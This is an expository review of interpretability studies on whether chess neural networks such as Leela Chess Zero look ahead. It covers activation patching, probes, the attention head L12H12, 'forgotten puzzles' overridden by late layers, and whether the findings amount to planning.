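Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero. In normal play, it runs a handwritten tree search and uses its neural network to guide which moves to explore. Researchers who study look-ahead switch off the search and use the move the network outputs in a single forward pass.

The search visits promising moves more often than poor ones. If N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a in position s, the network learns to predict each move's share:

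target(a | s) = N(s, a) / Σ N(s, b), summed over all moves b

If the search visited one move 600 times and two others 150 and 50 times, the training targets for those moves are 75%, 19% and 6%. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier Leela model produced the training games, so the version studied in the paper learned from games that another model had played.

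Training a chess network to predict a planner's choices amounts to behavior cloning. Most games soon reach positions that never occurred in training, so the network may have to look ahead to predict what the planner would choose.

The network has about 109 million parameters in 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store later moves on the squares they involve.

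### Strong play without search

Without search, Leela's network has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It could play that well by looking ahead or by recognizing a very large number of patterns.

The same question arises for a chess transformer that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They used Stockfish, a leading search-based program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

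The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) advises against calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

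Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in training, which rules out simple memorization, but the network could still estimate values from familiar features, such as an exposed king, without representing any later move. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth would help a network that looks ahead step by step, but it also helps with other kinds of computation.

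Accuracy on harder puzzles doesn't settle whether a network looks ahead either. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained image and video generators to mark the best move on a picture of the board. For each puzzle, they found the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish chooses the right move. On the 462 puzzles that needed a depth of six or more, the video model was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a simple rule that prefers checkmates, then captures, then checks.

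The video model's accuracy fell from 69% to 48% once Stockfish needed more than the shallowest search, but changed little as the required depth rose from 2 to 30. If the model searched one move at a time, we might expect a steadier decline. It may instead recognize the kinds of moves that tend to work, even when proving they work takes a long calculation.

### A knight sacrifice with a rook move behind it

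Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions where it was most likely to occur. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network couldn't, which left about 22,500. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

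In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows, so a network that looks ahead should represent something about h4 before it moves the knight.

To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position into the original, and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell:

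log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

In the example, patching the changed square, h6, had the largest effect in the early layers, while h4 mattered most in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The same sequence appeared across the set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the next most influential square lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

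### From the later square to the earlier one

The rook's square can affect the knight move only if information travels from h4 to g6. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, appears to carry it. When the researchers patched one head at a time, this head had by far the largest average effect.

They then set one of this head's attention weights to zero, the one that controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing that one weight had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

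Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the way knights, bishops or rooks move. In the example, a rook on h4 would give checkmate, and the "rook heads" could carry information from h4 to the squares it attacks. Blocking this information in the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

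This is strong evidence that the network uses information about the square where the later move lands. The effects were stronger in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square the first piece moved to, as in the example. These made up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection.

### What the probe adds

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the third move. Given the landing square t of the first move, it scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third:

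score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. A second probe then predicts where the piece comes from. The first probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

The random network is a weak baseline, because a probe given the first move might predict the third from features such as which pieces attack the king. The selection of positions also favors high accuracy, because it keeps only those with one clear line that the network solves.

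Razlighi and colleagues used stronger baselines when they probed their image model for the opponent's reply and the player's next move. One baseline probe received a detailed description of the board and the correct first move. The table gives average precision in percent, which is high when a probe ranks the correct squares near the top.

| Probe input | Opponent's reply | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|
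| Board description | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| Board description and correct first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The trained model's advantage over the best baseline is only 7.0 and 5.7 points. Because this image model is much weaker than Leela, we cannot tell from these results how Leela would compare with the same baselines. The results still show how much of a future move a probe can infer from the board, so for Leela, the interventions are better evidence than the probe's 92% accuracy.

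### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth turns, the fifth and seventh moves of the line. Cruz sorted puzzles by whether each successive move lands on a new square or a repeated one. The knight sacrifice is type 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4.

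Among three-move puzzles, patching L12H12 had its largest effect on type 112, where it lowered the log-odds by 0.73, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. No single head had a strong effect when all three moves landed on different squares. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate.

Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect was strongest in type 11223, in which the opponent captures twice before the player moves elsewhere. It was almost absent in type 11233, in which the fifth move captures a piece that has just moved. Probes could read the seventh move with only low accuracy, though they did better than probes on a random network. Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

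L12H12 seems to carry information from the fifth move's square much as it does from the third's. Cruz interprets this as a general mechanism that the network reuses at different distances. The behavior could also be a learned response to certain patterns of captures, and Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

When an opponent's move landed on a square that no other move landed on, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, although probes could partly decode the move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. In ordinary chess, a player has to consider several possible replies, and the patching experiments provide little evidence that Leela's network does so.

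### Two candidate lines at once

Planning also requires comparing alternatives. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disturbing the landing square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. So a later step in one line can affect the choice between two lines. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single solution. L12H12 appeared to carry information along each line separately.

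Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features and identified the 100 that most influenced each of the two leading moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. Switching off a feature usually affected later features for the same move more than those for the other move.

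The network therefore seems to work on several moves in parallel and compare their scores at the end. This would count as evaluation if each score reflected where the move leads. In the position Lin and colleagues examined most closely, the scores also reflected a good deal of caution. White could checkmate immediately, but the network assigned that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers switched off a feature that detected White's own pawn on g2, the probability of checkmate rose to 90.6%. They attribute the error to the network weighting defense too heavily.

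### Correct solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found such errors in thousands of positions by reading a move from each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To see what the network would play after a given layer, they set the outputs of all later attention and feedforward parts to zero, kept the normalization steps, and passed the result to the part that scores moves. These early readings are legible as chess. They tend to progress from greedy captures to checks and then to subtler moves, and they become stronger with depth:

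| Move read after | Rating in the researchers' tournament |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

In what Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer prefers the correct move but the full network does not. Using nearly the same selection rules as before, they found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network found the remaining moves once the correct first move had been played. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution.

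The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these positions and found that look-ahead still works there, and that the middle layer does not find the answer by luck. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in solved ones. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, although the random-network baseline was lower too.

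To find out what overrides the solutions, the team measured which kinds of moves each layer prefers. Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation gives numbers c for concepts such as the safety of one's own king. The average change in a concept, weighted by the layer's move probabilities, shows how much that layer favors it:

preference = Σ P(move) · [ c(after the move) − c(before it) ]

Early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent, and late layers increasingly favored safety. The researchers then pushed the activations against the late preference, using a direction g calculated from ordinary positions:

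h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · g / ‖g‖

The best setting was in layer 13, just before the last layer, and reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with this setting but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override, but weaker evidence that look-ahead supplied each recovered move. More than three quarters of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are checks, and a similar share are captures, so a general push toward aggressive play should produce many of them even without look-ahead. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved.

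### From an internal algorithm to behavior

The forgotten puzzles show that a network can fail to play the move its look-ahead algorithm favors, even when the algorithm works and influences the output. Look-ahead raises the score of the winning move, but another part of the network raises the score of a safer move by more.

A wrong move also doesn't show by itself that a network failed to look ahead. If Leela misses a mate in two, one of its layers may still have found the mate. Likewise, if a Decision Transformer fails to stitch in a behavioral test, it did not act on a suitable plan, but one of its layers may still have computed one.

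The training objective does not explain the error. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had been in the training data, the network would have learned to prefer the solution. The researchers think the network learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and applies it here too. The last layer helps in general, raising the tournament rating by about 600 points.

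Miłosz and colleagues found a related tension between solving puzzles and playing well when they trained a newer Leela network further. One version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost about 260 rating points in play. Their preferred method trained the network on games it played against itself without search, while keeping its move probabilities close to the original ones. This raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% without weakening play. They conjecture that such training reverses the override in the late layers, but they did not examine the network's internals to check. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the solution was already its second-ranked move.

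### A chess network that takes a skill level as input

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines an input similar to a target return, though no study in this group examines a target return itself. The network, Maia-3, imitates human players and takes a rating as an input, so a user can ask the same network to play like a beginner or an expert, much as a user of a Decision Transformer asks for a low or a high return.

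Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

depth = Σ (layer × effect of its heads) / Σ (effect of its heads)

Raising the requested rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. For forks by other pieces, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. So the requested rating changes the model's internal computation as well as the move it chooses.

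The shift does not look like longer look-ahead. If a higher rating made the network calculate further, we would expect longer mates to shift more. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the winning move shifted by an extra 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three. These differences are within the margin of error. Even blunders shifted 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. Litman did not test whether the network represents later moves, so it may still look ahead to some degree at every rating.

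### Training on one move or on the whole line

Razlighi and colleagues directly tested how the training target affects a model's use of distant information. They built mazes with two corridors that were identical except that one was blocked some distance away, so the right first step depended entirely on which corridor was blocked. A video model trained to draw only the first step responded to walls one or two squares away, but its choices were random when the wall was five or more squares away. With the same amount of training, a model that drew the next eight steps was correct at least 99% of the time when the wall was up to eight squares away, and 91.6% of the time when it was twelve squares away.

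A third model was trained on every step of the same routes, but with each move as a separate example. With equal training, its accuracy was still close to chance for walls three to eight squares away. With eight times as much training, it reached 94.2%. So training on single moves can teach a network to use distant consequences, but slowly. The standard Decision Transformer's loss also covers only one action at a time, but the model processes whole sequences, so the result may not carry over exactly.

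### Whether this is planning

The results for Leela's network show look-ahead, but they fall short of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, mainly the one that requires evaluation.

The first condition, forming a plan, is partly satisfied. The network contains information about two or more of the player's own moves, but it represents the opponent's replies less clearly. The third condition, influence on action, is well supported for a substantial share of the selected puzzles. The evidence for evaluation is that blocking the consequences of the third move lowers the score of the first, and disturbing one candidate line can favor another. These results fit a network that rates lines by where they lead, but they also fit one that has learned which combinations of squares and pieces usually make a sacrifice work. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines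 of play, and they do not claim to have found search.

The forgotten puzzles also give reason for doubt. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after its own move and after the correct move, the part that predicts the result of the game rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. The network can therefore recognize the better position once it is on the board, but it does not reliably make that comparison before it moves.

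Leela's network is also limited in how far it can calculate because it has only 15 layers, and information from the third move reaches the first move's square only around layer 12. A handwritten search can run longer in a hard position, and the Sokoban network can walk in circles to gain computing time, but Leela's network does the same amount of computation on every position. It could calculate a short line or several lines in parallel, but probably not run a long search in which each result determines what to examine next.

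The studies also don't show how often the network looks ahead. The researchers chose tactical puzzles with one clear winning line, usually a forcing one, so that they would know which future moves to look for. Many chess positions have no single best continuation, and a network could handle most of those by pattern recognition and still produce the same results in these experiments.
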